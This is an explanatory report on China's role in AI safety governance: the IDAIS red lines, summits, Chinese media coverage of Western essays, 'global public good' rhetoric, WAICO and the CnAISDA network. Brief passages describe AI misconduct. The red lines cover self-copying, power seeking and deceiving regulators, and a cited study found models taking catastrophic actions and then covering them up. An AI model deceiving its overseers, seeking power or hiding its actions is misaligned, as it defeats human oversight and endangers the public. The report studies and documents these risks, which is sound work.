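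The March 2024 statement is the best known of the five because it names specific things that AI systems must never do. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five limits:

1. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
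2. No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

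The fifth limit, on deception, protects the others because tests are of little use if a model can fool the tester. The limits on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a developer could in principle look for violations before release. Violations of the limit on power seeking, which forbids actions, may become visible only once a system is in use.

The signatories did not specify how much extra power is undue or how large a boost to a weapons designer is substantial, and recognising a breach would require those definitions. They asked researchers to turn the red lines into workable tests before any model came close to crossing them. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour, and automated evaluation under human oversight.

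They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that a model would not cross a red line, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If a developer failed to show this, regulators would have reason enough to hold the model back, even if they had not seen it cross a line. The Venice statement added early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing.

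For enforcement, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. No government had agreed to anything like this, and it would be a lot to ask of China or the United States.

The same scientists' later statements suggest that some models have come close to the lines. Their 2025 finding about models that undermine control is relevant to the line on deception. Their London statement that frontier systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser is relevant to the line on cyberattacks. Whether any model has crossed a line depends on how one interprets words such as "consistently" and "autonomously". In 2025 the scientists were still calling for an international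 body to coordinate standards and verification.

### Summits and a shared scientific report

The Chinese government publicly joined the international discussion of AI safety at the UK AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Delegates from 28 governments attended, including those of the United States and China, according to the University of Oxford's *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023). China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, and signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse and problems of control.

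The declaration imposed no new requirements. Sheehan points out that China had other reasons to sign, since its officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would shut them out of international rule-making. On the second day, a group of governments and companies issued a statement on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names neither China nor any Chinese company among them.

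According to Sheehan, the Chinese company Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Chinese scientists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose interim version came out at the summit. The British government had commissioned the report, a review of the evidence, and Bengio led it.

Chinese participation in that review has continued. The 2026 edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists China, but not the United States, among the countries and organisations that nominated members of the expert panel. Yao and Zhang were still senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to the writing group. The panel gave only technical feedback and the report recommends no specific policies, so taking part did not commit Beijing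 to anything. The industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic and South Korea's Naver but no Chinese AI developer, which suggests that this channel reaches Chinese scientists and officials better than it reaches Chinese companies.

Speakers in Shanghai soon used the language of these meetings. In July 2024 Zhuang Mudi, a senior city government official, mentioned the Bletchley Declaration alongside China's own Global AI Governance Initiative when he opened Concordia's forum at WAIC. Bengio then presented the interim report (Concordia AI, 2024). Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported spending a third of AI research money on safety, the same share as in the 2023 paper and the Beijing statement. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke in favour of red lines. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, said its safety benchmark helped assess "red lines or bottom lines" in AI development.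 The shared language may reflect the meetings' influence, though Chinese officials had long used "red line" in other fields, such as for the minimum area of farmland.

### Western essays in the Chinese press

A much larger audience learned about these ideas through technology news. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four recent essays on superintelligence.

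| Essay | Main argument | Chinese items found | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through a state-led AI project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
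| *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

The best coverage came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging platform WeChat with millions of followers each. Financial outlets such as Sina Finance and Wall Street News covered all four essays. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. State-affiliated organizations showed little interest, though The Paper covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

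The readership figures are based on view counts. Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. One person may account for several views, and a view does not mean that anyone finished the article. The figures also do not show whether officials or AI developers were among the readers. Some of the attention had little to do with safety. Aschenbrenner's essay got a second wave of coverage a year later because his hedge fund was doing well.

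The study describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, but 85 percent of the 61 primary sources express no position on the essay. The coverage is therefore better evidence that people in China can discuss these ideas freely than that they agree with them.

Chinese writers also often left out competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, and only 18 percent of those on Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. One translator replaced the Party with "large state entities". The original essays were freely accessible in China, so the author thinks that writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves rather than on state instructions. The cuts probably made the warnings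 about AI easier for Chinese readers to accept, but they also hid how far some Western writers on AI safety see China as the adversary.

### From foreign debate to Chinese regulation

Articles like these may influence policy if Sheehan is right about how Chinese AI regulation develops. According to AI Frontiers' summary of his account, Chinese scholars, journalists and corporate researchers study foreign debates about AI and bring them into the regulatory process at home. For example, a Western scientist's warning might first be summarised on WeChat or in a Chinese company's research report. Scholars would then reframe it to suit Chinese policy, and the ministries that consult them could use the result when drafting rules.

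The scholars' role is the best documented, because they sit on the advisory bodies and sign the international statements. Testing work at CAICT, a body under a Chinese ministry, shows foreign influence more clearly than most other examples. Its report on Fangsheng, a platform for evaluating AI models, prominently cited Hinton's concern that AI could take over from humanity. According to IAPS, one Fangsheng benchmark apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own. Hinton's warning may have helped shape that test.

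An early version of TC260's technical standard for generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. When the committee began turning it into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left these risks out. The journalists' influence is mostly conjecture. AI Frontiers suggests only that technology writers may influence policymakers and key employees at AI companies.

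AI safety warnings from abroad can also be less persuasive in China, because readers who accept the danger but think it is far off have much less reason to slow down. Many American warnings are based on the assumption that AI systems will soon speed up AI research itself, perhaps faster than people can control. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are working on this too, but have less computing power and believe that acceleration is still far off. He thinks policymakers share that outlook.

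These ideas can also change meaning in China. Xi spoke of AI loss of control at WAIC in July 2026, which DigiChina's *Forum* identifies as his first known mention of it. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal described human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. Western safety researchers usually use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend.

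### A foreign import?

Chinese scientists and officials were discussing AI safety before the international summits and dialogues of 2023, so Western activists did not introduce the idea through those meetings. Huang wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. Yao began referring to safety problems in public talks around 2020, and Gao's paper on AGI came out in 2021. In September of that year, the science ministry's expert committee published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". All of this happened before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the first IDAIS meeting. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words about human control in October 2023, shortly before China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

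The critic has a better case about where the arguments came from. Gao and his co-authors took much of their argument from Bostrom, and Sheehan notes that similar claims were already circulating widely abroad. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004. But Yao and Gao took up the subject years before foreign governments invited Chinese officials to discuss it. Zhang Bo's complaint about unpredictable neural networks also seems to come more from his own field than from any Western book.

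Some ideas, mostly about governance, have travelled out of China. China Daily reported that the 2026 international safety report highlighted the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who served on the UN's advisory body on AI, said at the 2024 Shanghai forum that China's future AI law should be a "calling card" for its model of governance. Technical ideas are harder to trace to one side. The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 called for systems that are safe by design, which resembles Zhou's wish to build safety in from the start. But Bengio and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song had already urged the same thing at the 2024 forum.

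Chinese scholars now also speak directly to American politicians. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng took part in a panel on existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. Several Chinese websites then carried a commentary on the event that described Sanders's proposal for an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements.

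## How has the idea of AI safety as a global public good been used in China?

The claim that AI safety is a "global public good" sounds more like Chinese official language than any other idea that Chinese and Western scientists have worked out together. China's leaders also speak of AI and "international public goods", but they usually mean something different. The scientists and scholars mean safety, in the form of tests, research and precautions that protect every country. Premier Li Qiang and Xi mainly mean AI itself, in the form of open models, training and useful applications for developing countries, which a government could provide without making AI any safer.

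### Why nobody wants to pay for a public good

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from benefiting. A global public good has both properties across borders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples. Many other goods have only one of the properties. Anyone can fish the open ocean, but the fish run out, while a satellite network can serve many users at once, but its operator can cut people off.

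Countries tend to supply too little of a public good because whoever pays bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that two countries, A and B, could develop a test that shows whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. The numbers here are invented. The test costs 3 to develop and is worth 2 to each country, whichever of them develops it. Together they would gain 4 for a cost of 3, so the test is worth having. If both agree to pay, they split the cost. Their net gains are:

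| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| **A does not pay** | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A does better by not paying, whatever B does. If B pays, A gets 2 by not paying and only 0.5 by paying too. If B does not pay, A gets 0 by not paying and loses 1 by paying alone. B has the same payoffs, so neither pays and both get 0, although each would have got 0.5 if both had paid. Adding more countries would not help. Ten countries that each valued the test at 2 would gain 20 in total, but none of them would spend 3 to get 2.

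An agreement can solve the problem if each country's payment depends on the other's and each can check that the other has paid. The problem also disappears if one country gains enough to pay for everything itself. If the test were worth 4 to A, A would pay the full 3 and still gain 1, and B would get its 2 for nothing. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers may sometimes supply AI safety in this way, such as by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They add that if great powers act without coordination, they could also speed up the race between them.

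AI companies have a similar problem, because a developer pays for its own safety work while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals who can copy the method.

### Best efforts and weakest links

Sharing the cost is only part of the difficulty, because countries' efforts can combine in different ways. Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1, again with invented numbers. For what Blomquist and colleagues call a "single best-shot" good, only the largest effort counts, and everyone enjoys a level of 9. For an "aggregate" good, the efforts add up to 15. For a "weakest link" good, the smallest effort sets the limit, and everyone gets a level of 1.

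AI safety includes all of them:

| Part of AI safety | How efforts combine | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Research, such as a way to prove that a system behaves as specified | Best effort | One laboratory can supply everyone |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Best effort to invent them; combined effort to make them a common standard | Developers may move to countries that do not require the tests |
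| Warnings about incidents | Combined effort, with gaps where a country stays silent | Each report helps everyone, but a hidden incident may recur elsewhere |
| Safe deployment | Weakest link | One careless developer or government can put every country at risk |

With a weakest-link good, a country can often achieve more by helping another country than by doing more itself. If the country at 9 raised its own effort to 10, nobody would be any safer, but helping the country at 1 to reach 3 would triple everyone's protection. Public health officials use the same reasoning when they pay for disease monitoring abroad.

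Some of these goods are also less public than they look. A laboratory can keep its tests secret, sometimes with good reason, because developers could train a model to pass questions they have already seen. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, research money and skilled people are rival and excludable. For example, a chip running safety tests in Shanghai cannot train a model in Hangzhou at the same time. A country that publishes an excellent test also cannot make other countries use it.

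### The scholars' version

Shanghai AI Laboratory brought the phrase to a large Chinese audience in July 2024, when it released *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a report written with a group of influential policy advisers, at WAIC. According to Sheehan, the report urged governments to treat the outputs of safety research, such as risk assessment tools and resource libraries, as public goods, funded by the public and distributed by international networks of safety-focused institutions. These are best-effort goods, which a single well-funded laboratory can supply. The proposal also suited Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes such tools and could expect a share of the money.

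Blomquist and colleagues read the report more broadly. In their view, it considers safety together with reliability and fairness, and treats the ability to govern AI as a shared resource, because countries can learn from one another's rules without using them up. Readers could therefore find in the report both a specific plan for sharing tests and a general case for international cooperation, and diplomats would find the general case much easier to adopt.

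The IDAIS scientists gave the phrase its most demanding meaning in Venice that September, when they wrote that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Gardels reprinted their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine he edits. The scientists wanted an international body to ensure that every participating state adopted minimum precautions: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires that would signal danger. That would deal with the weakest links. They also wanted states, companies and philanthropists to set up global funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. The two countries in the example above would need such verification before either agreed to pay.

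Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took part in the Venice meeting, and their university, Tsinghua, repeated the phrase "global public good" in the headline of its announcement, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

Even in September 2024, people outside China were using the phrase loosely. A few lines before the recommendations, Gardels described them as common ground for "regulating AI as a global public good", without the word "safety". The same month, Bengio and 20 other researchers and policy experts signed the Manhattan Declaration, which links AI to goals such as better health and education. Blomquist and colleagues summarise the declaration as promoting AI as a global public good. A UN advisory body used the term for pooled scientific knowledge. The phrase therefore had no settled meaning for Chinese officials to distort when they applied it to AI itself.

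### What the 2025 paper doubted

The March 2025 paper came from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment. Its authors included Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, Sheehan and Singer of Carnegie, and two Chinese policy scholars, Zhao Jing and Jia Kai, who also appear to have worked on the Shanghai report. The paper notes that not every author agreed with every point, and it recommends no particular policy.

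They listed seven things that the public good might be, including controllable AI systems, shared scientific understanding, human autonomy, "equitable AI development capacity" and AI systems that serve humanity's interests. They declined to choose one. Beijing's later usage is close to the last two, so it falls within what these safety-minded scholars considered possible.

Their main reservation, which they called the "safety-capability paradox", was that some findings make AI both safer and more powerful. Interpretability research, for example, shows what happens inside a model, which helps researchers supervise it but also helps them build a stronger one. Research on aligning models with human aims, making them more reliable and supervising very capable systems has the same problem. Sharing such work may strengthen a rival, so a government is likely to refuse if it fears the rival's progress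 more than it fears accidents.

Other work is easier to separate from capability. The paper lists tools that detect harmful output, testing procedures, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. For sensitive findings, it suggests using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the main principles while withholding technical details. This narrows the claim considerably, because much of the research that safety scientists care about most would not be shared as a public good, at least between China and the United States.

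They also worried about "safety-washing", in which a company presents an advance in capability as an advance in safety. A broad definition of public goods makes this easier, because a laboratory can call almost any useful tool a contribution to the world.

The phrase could also weaken accountability. A handful of companies and states build the most capable systems, so it makes sense to hold them responsible, but they may find it easier to avoid that responsibility if safety becomes everyone's duty. Developing countries may object because safety rules could slow their access to a technology they need for growth. A similar complaint in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich and poor countries share a goal but not the same obligations. Companies might also do less safety research if they expected to have to give the results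 away.

The paper left open whether calling something a global public good had ever led countries to act together. That is also the main question about the phrase in China, and more recent official statements only partly answer it.

### The leaders' version

At the opening of WAIC on 26 July 2025, Li Qiang asked for a better balance between development and safety and presented AI as an international public good that benefits all humanity (TechNode, *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization, headquarter planned in Shanghai*, 2025). China put forward its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University's centre for AI governance, describes the plan and a second initiative on applying AI across industries as promoting "AI as an international public good". In both cases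 the public good is AI itself, and safety appears as a condition for developing it well.

Xi used slightly different words a year later, when he told WAIC in July 2026 that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi Calls for Equitable Global AI Governance, Unveils New Cooperation Body* (2026). The plural and the word "relating" make the phrase broad enough to include safety tests or incident warnings. But the contributions Xinhua lists next to it are China's governance proposals, its plan for building AI skills abroad, and its programme for international cooperation on applications.

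Xi's new pledges were of the same type. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. It would set up centres for AI applications with regional groupings including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). It would also give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. In July 2025, Chinese state outlets had already associated donations of MAZU to Mongolia and Djibouti with "global public goods", as International Intrigue's *Ready set code the AI race is on* reported. MAZU may well save lives by warning people of storms, but it does not address the dangers of AI.

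Xi did call for human control of AI in the same speech, but he made that a separate point from openness and from help for the Global South.

### What the Chinese words say

The usual Chinese term for a public good is *gonggong chanpin* (公共产品), literally "public product". It fits things that one country makes and gives to others, such as a model, a course or a weather system, but it fits restraint less well, even though a decision not to release a dangerous model may protect the whole world.

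"Public good" usually refers to safety only when the writer puts *anquan* in front of the term. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025) write in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, an article in a Chinese university journal, that China is expanding the supply of AI *anquan* public goods (人工智能安全公共产品). They connect this to Xi's ideas about common security among states, so "security" may be as good a translation as "safety". Xinhua Silk Road, a state-run business news service, has used both. Under a heading about "AI Safety Public Goods", it describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory turned Zhou Bowen's 45-degree principle into an "AI security public product". The scholars' sense of the term, in which safety is the good, has therefore survived in China, including in state media.

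Other Chinese texts use similar phrases without the word *anquan* (safety or security). After the 2024 conference where Shanghai AI Laboratory released its report, an article on the news site Huanqiu, *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), said China was working to provide the world with "more public goods" (更多公共产品), without specifying them. In July 2026, the Fudan scholar Jiang Tianjiao argued in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* that AI should become a "public resource" (公共资源) for common development rather than a tool of monopoly for a few countries. His proposals included opening source code and sharing more technology.

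Xi's first recommendation that month also urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing" (鼓励开源开放、合作共享) to advance innovation, industry and applications (People's Daily, 2026). Yao Xu and colleagues list open-source models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial applications among the ways China supplies AI as an international public good.

AI itself only partly meets the economists' definition of a public good. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut off any user, as with the satellite network. An open-weight model comes much closer, because millions of people can copy it without using it up and its maker cannot take the copies back. But people still need chips to run it, which are scarce and subject to export controls. The same openness makes the model's dangers hard to contain, so a release may provide more of one public good,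 access to AI, and less of another, safety.

Governments can also decide to exclude others. Blomquist and colleagues made this point in January 2025 about American restrictions on AI technology, which they thought could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". It now applies to Beijing as well, because the export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026, less than three months after Xi's speech, would let officials decide which foreigners receive the covered technology.

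### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In his 2025 speech, Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), provisionally based in Shanghai. Xi announced its creation in July 2026, and 29 countries signed the agreement as founding members. WAICO is the main institution China has built around this language, so its purpose helps show what the leaders mean.

Li and Xi presented WAICO chiefly as a way to meet the needs of the Global South. Li wanted it to help close the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. Xi said it would unite countries to promote AI development and governance. The Venice scientists had asked for a very different body, which would bring together national AI safety authorities and hold states to minimum precautions.

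WAICO could still improve safety by teaching officials in developing countries to evaluate models and report incidents. These countries will deploy many AI systems, but most have few people who can test them. Yao Xu and colleagues include safety evaluation tools among the things that richer and poorer countries should build together, though they list them last and computing infrastructure first. WAICO would have less effect on the risks of building frontier models, because companies in the United States and China build most of them, and caution in other countries would not necessarily make those companies more careful.

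The United Nations is closer to the scholars' idea. Its new scientific panel on AI has 40 members from around the world and provides assessments that every government can use. Xi told WAIC that the UN should have an important role. But *International Intrigue* reported talk that Beijing had proposed its own organisation partly because it doubted the UN's ability to coordinate and partly to shape cooperation itself.

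### Common ground or cheap diplomacy?

The scholars first used the phrase to talk about safety, while the leaders use it mainly to talk about AI itself and access to it. The Huanqiu article shows that Chinese media were already discussing public goods in general terms when the Shanghai report came out, and the phrase "international public goods" in Li's speech may have come from ordinary diplomatic language rather than from AI safety researchers. The change in meaning therefore does not prove that officials adopted the advocates' idea and dropped its focus on safety.

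People who see a basis for cooperation can point to the overlap. A Chinese scholar who wants funding for shared safety tests can now present them as something the leadership has promised the world. Xue Lan, who has warned about catastrophic AI risk since 2023, may be trying something similar. In August 2026, he and Chen Ying, a specialist in Xi's political thought, published *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* on the theory page of People's Daily. The title uses the leaders' vocabulary and does not mention safety.

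Rivals have shared safety technology before. During the Cold War, Sheehan notes, the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because an accident on either side could have been disastrous for both. He adds that nobody has yet invented an equivalent for AI. If someone did, both governments would already have a respectable reason to share it.

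Sceptics can point to the limits of China's offer. Its 5,000 training places over five years come to 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. The pledges that Xinhua and Global Times reported from Xi's speech include no money for safety research, no shared tests and no system for reporting AI incidents.

The offers also benefit China. Yao Xu and colleagues report that a Malaysian company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Each country that builds on Chinese technology adds to China's market and influence, so Beijing has reason to keep supplying the technology even if no other government contributes. In this respect, China is like the country in the earlier example for which the test is worth 4. But it has no comparable reason of its own to pay for tests that would mostly protect other people.

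The speech also had a competitive side. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American technology restrictions. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, described Xi's vision as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Scholars in Beijing know how this looks from abroad, and Tsinghua University's centre for international security and strategy (CISS) titled a podcast segment on American views of WAICO "A Geopolitical Instrument or a Multilateral Public Good".

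An organisation can be both, and training courses are useful even if the donor gains influence from them. But on the evidence up to October 2026, the sceptics are closer to the truth about safety. China has put people, technology and a new international organisation behind the idea that AI should be a public good, but much less behind the idea that AI safety should be one. Most of the support for the second idea has come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the scholars around it. WAICO could change this fairly cheaply by paying for a shared set of safety tests or running an incident register open to non-members. Both are among the kinds of safety work that Blomquist and colleagues think countries can share without helping a rival build stronger models.

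## Why did China form a safety network instead of a state AI safety institute?

In February 2025, China launched its counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as a network of eight existing organisations rather than a new government agency. This gave the advocates the national body they had wanted for dealing with the foreign institutes. But as far as outsiders can tell, it came without staff or money of its own, or any power to make companies hand over their models. The most likely explanation is that a network let Beijing take part in international discussions without having to choose among rival institutions or restrain Chinese developers.

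### What the foreign institutes do

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Both were new government organisations. They test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as making it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. They also research how to judge safety, including through safety cases, and help develop standards. Because the institutes are part of government, ministers can ask their own experts what a new model can do.

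In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with nine countries and the European Union as its first members. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. DigiChina recorded several private guesses about why China was not included. Chinese ministries may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The lack of a Chinese institute at least partly kept China out of the institutes' joint technical work. This gave advocates an argument for creating an institute that could persuade even officials with no particular fear of AI catastrophe.

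### From a conference panel to Paris

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, raised the idea of a Chinese institute on a panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024, and several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Some people took this as a sign that it might back an institute, though the decision did not mention one. A senior official in Jiangsu province then wrote about the same goal in People's Daily, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

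Most of the lobbying happened in private. The fullest account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews. It describes months of rumours and debate over what form a Chinese institute would take, who would lead it and who would belong. Several groups seemed to be bidding for the role, apparently including the new municipal institutes in Shanghai and Beijing. Websites claiming to represent a national institute also appeared. DigiChina found a site, first archived in September 2024, that used the same Chinese name as CnAISDA but a different English one, and listed no people or organisations.

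That September, Zeng showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. So someone had settled on a network, or was at least promoting one, five months before the launch.

Foreigners had no single Chinese body to approach. In October 2024, IAPS recommended five bodies for different topics: CAICT for testing, Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, TC260 for standards, and BAAI and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua for international cooperation. All except TC260 later became part of CnAISDA, either directly or through a parent university.

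By the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, a network was no longer an unusual choice. Ten jurisdictions had safety institutes by then, and Canada, France and India had divided the work among existing organisations.

CnAISDA debuted at an official side event of that summit on 11 February. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2025), in *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, more than 60 experts took part, and Xue told them that the new body would represent China in dealings with safety institutes worldwide. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, argued that extreme risks such as loss of control depend mainly on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory under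 China's industry ministry, spoke mostly about what AI could do for farming, business and medicine.

The founders also circulated proposals for the UN to be the central forum, with safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it, and for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. In the English version, they called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is a little softer because it includes early warnings about such systems but not thresholds, which would have to be set at a definite level. Singer and colleagues point out that France and India had launched their own bodies a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. In addressing such dangers, the Chinese founders were closer to the original British idea than some democracies were.

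### Official backing at WAIC 2025

The founders said from the start that they had the government's support, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that no official had yet confirmed it in public. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), confirmed it at WAIC, saying that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". He was speaking at a three-hour plenary that CnAISDA had organised, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety.

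A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had guessed that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's appearance fits that guess but does not show that the commission funds or supervises CnAISDA.

At the same session Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered this significant because of CAICT's role in testing and policy. The most concrete result of the plenary was a revision of the voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Signatories now also promised to take part in international dialogues on AI safety, which suited a body set up largely for such dialogue.

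### The eight members

| Member | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | CnAISDA's address and phone number, and several of its best-known experts, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan |
| Peking University | Academic research |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Experience of building large models, and OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform |
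| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | International meetings, and joint red teaming with Singapore |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Technical research under Yao's leadership |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Model testing, and links to companies through an industry alliance |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Administrative support for industry bodies |

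Some members had already done relevant research. In March 2025, for example, researchers from Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute published a study of how AI agents behave in high-stakes situations such as wars and pandemics. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. Many of the models took catastrophic actions without any malicious prompting and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

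CCID is the surprising name on the list, as it had played little part in international discussions of AI. It sits under the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration for CnAISDA, as it does for trade associations, or may represent the interests of AI development among so many safety specialists. The second explanation would fit CnAISDA's name, which includes both "safety" and "development".

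### What the design leaves out

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 发展与安全研究网络 ("development and safety research network"), puts development before safety, while its usual English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen each order for its audience. That is plausible, but Tsinghua's English announcement of the launch uses both orders, so the difference may partly be carelessness. Pairing the two words was the safer choice politically, because balancing development and security is one of Xi's main themes.

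A network also spared the government from having to choose among Tsinghua, Zeng's group, the Shanghai laboratory and others, each of which had a reasonable claim to be the single national institute. Paul Triolo, who contributed to the account of WAIC 2026 by Graylin and colleagues, thinks the choice of a network also reflects habit. Beijing often governs strategic technologies, such as semiconductors and quantum computing, through overlapping institutions.

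This arrangement leaves CnAISDA with few resources of its own. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that the network had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese. At the launch, its English site listed ten experts but no director. Its legal status is also unclear. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, though all its members are subject to state supervision.

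The difference from Britain is large, although the British institute also works with many outside partners. The British staff and budget figures come from Singer and colleagues (2025).

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | New government organisation | Network of existing bodies, legal status unclear |
| Budget | £50 million a year | None of its own as of October 2025 |
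| Staff | More than 100, full-time | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Testing | Tests models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities | Members run tests under their own names |
| Access to models | Works through the companies that build them | No known right of access |
| International work | One task among several | Main task |

The British institute serves as secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Chinese experts help to write. Shanghai AI Laboratory also used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, for its 2025 study of frontier risks.

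Access to models is probably the most important gap. Anyone can test a model after its release, but catching dangers before then requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right to demand the model. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. Yet he found little public evidence that it could require Alibaba, DeepSeek or other companies to hand over unreleased models, or that its findings automatically affected regulatory approval. The laboratory also builds its own models, so a company might reasonably hesitate to show it an unfinished product.

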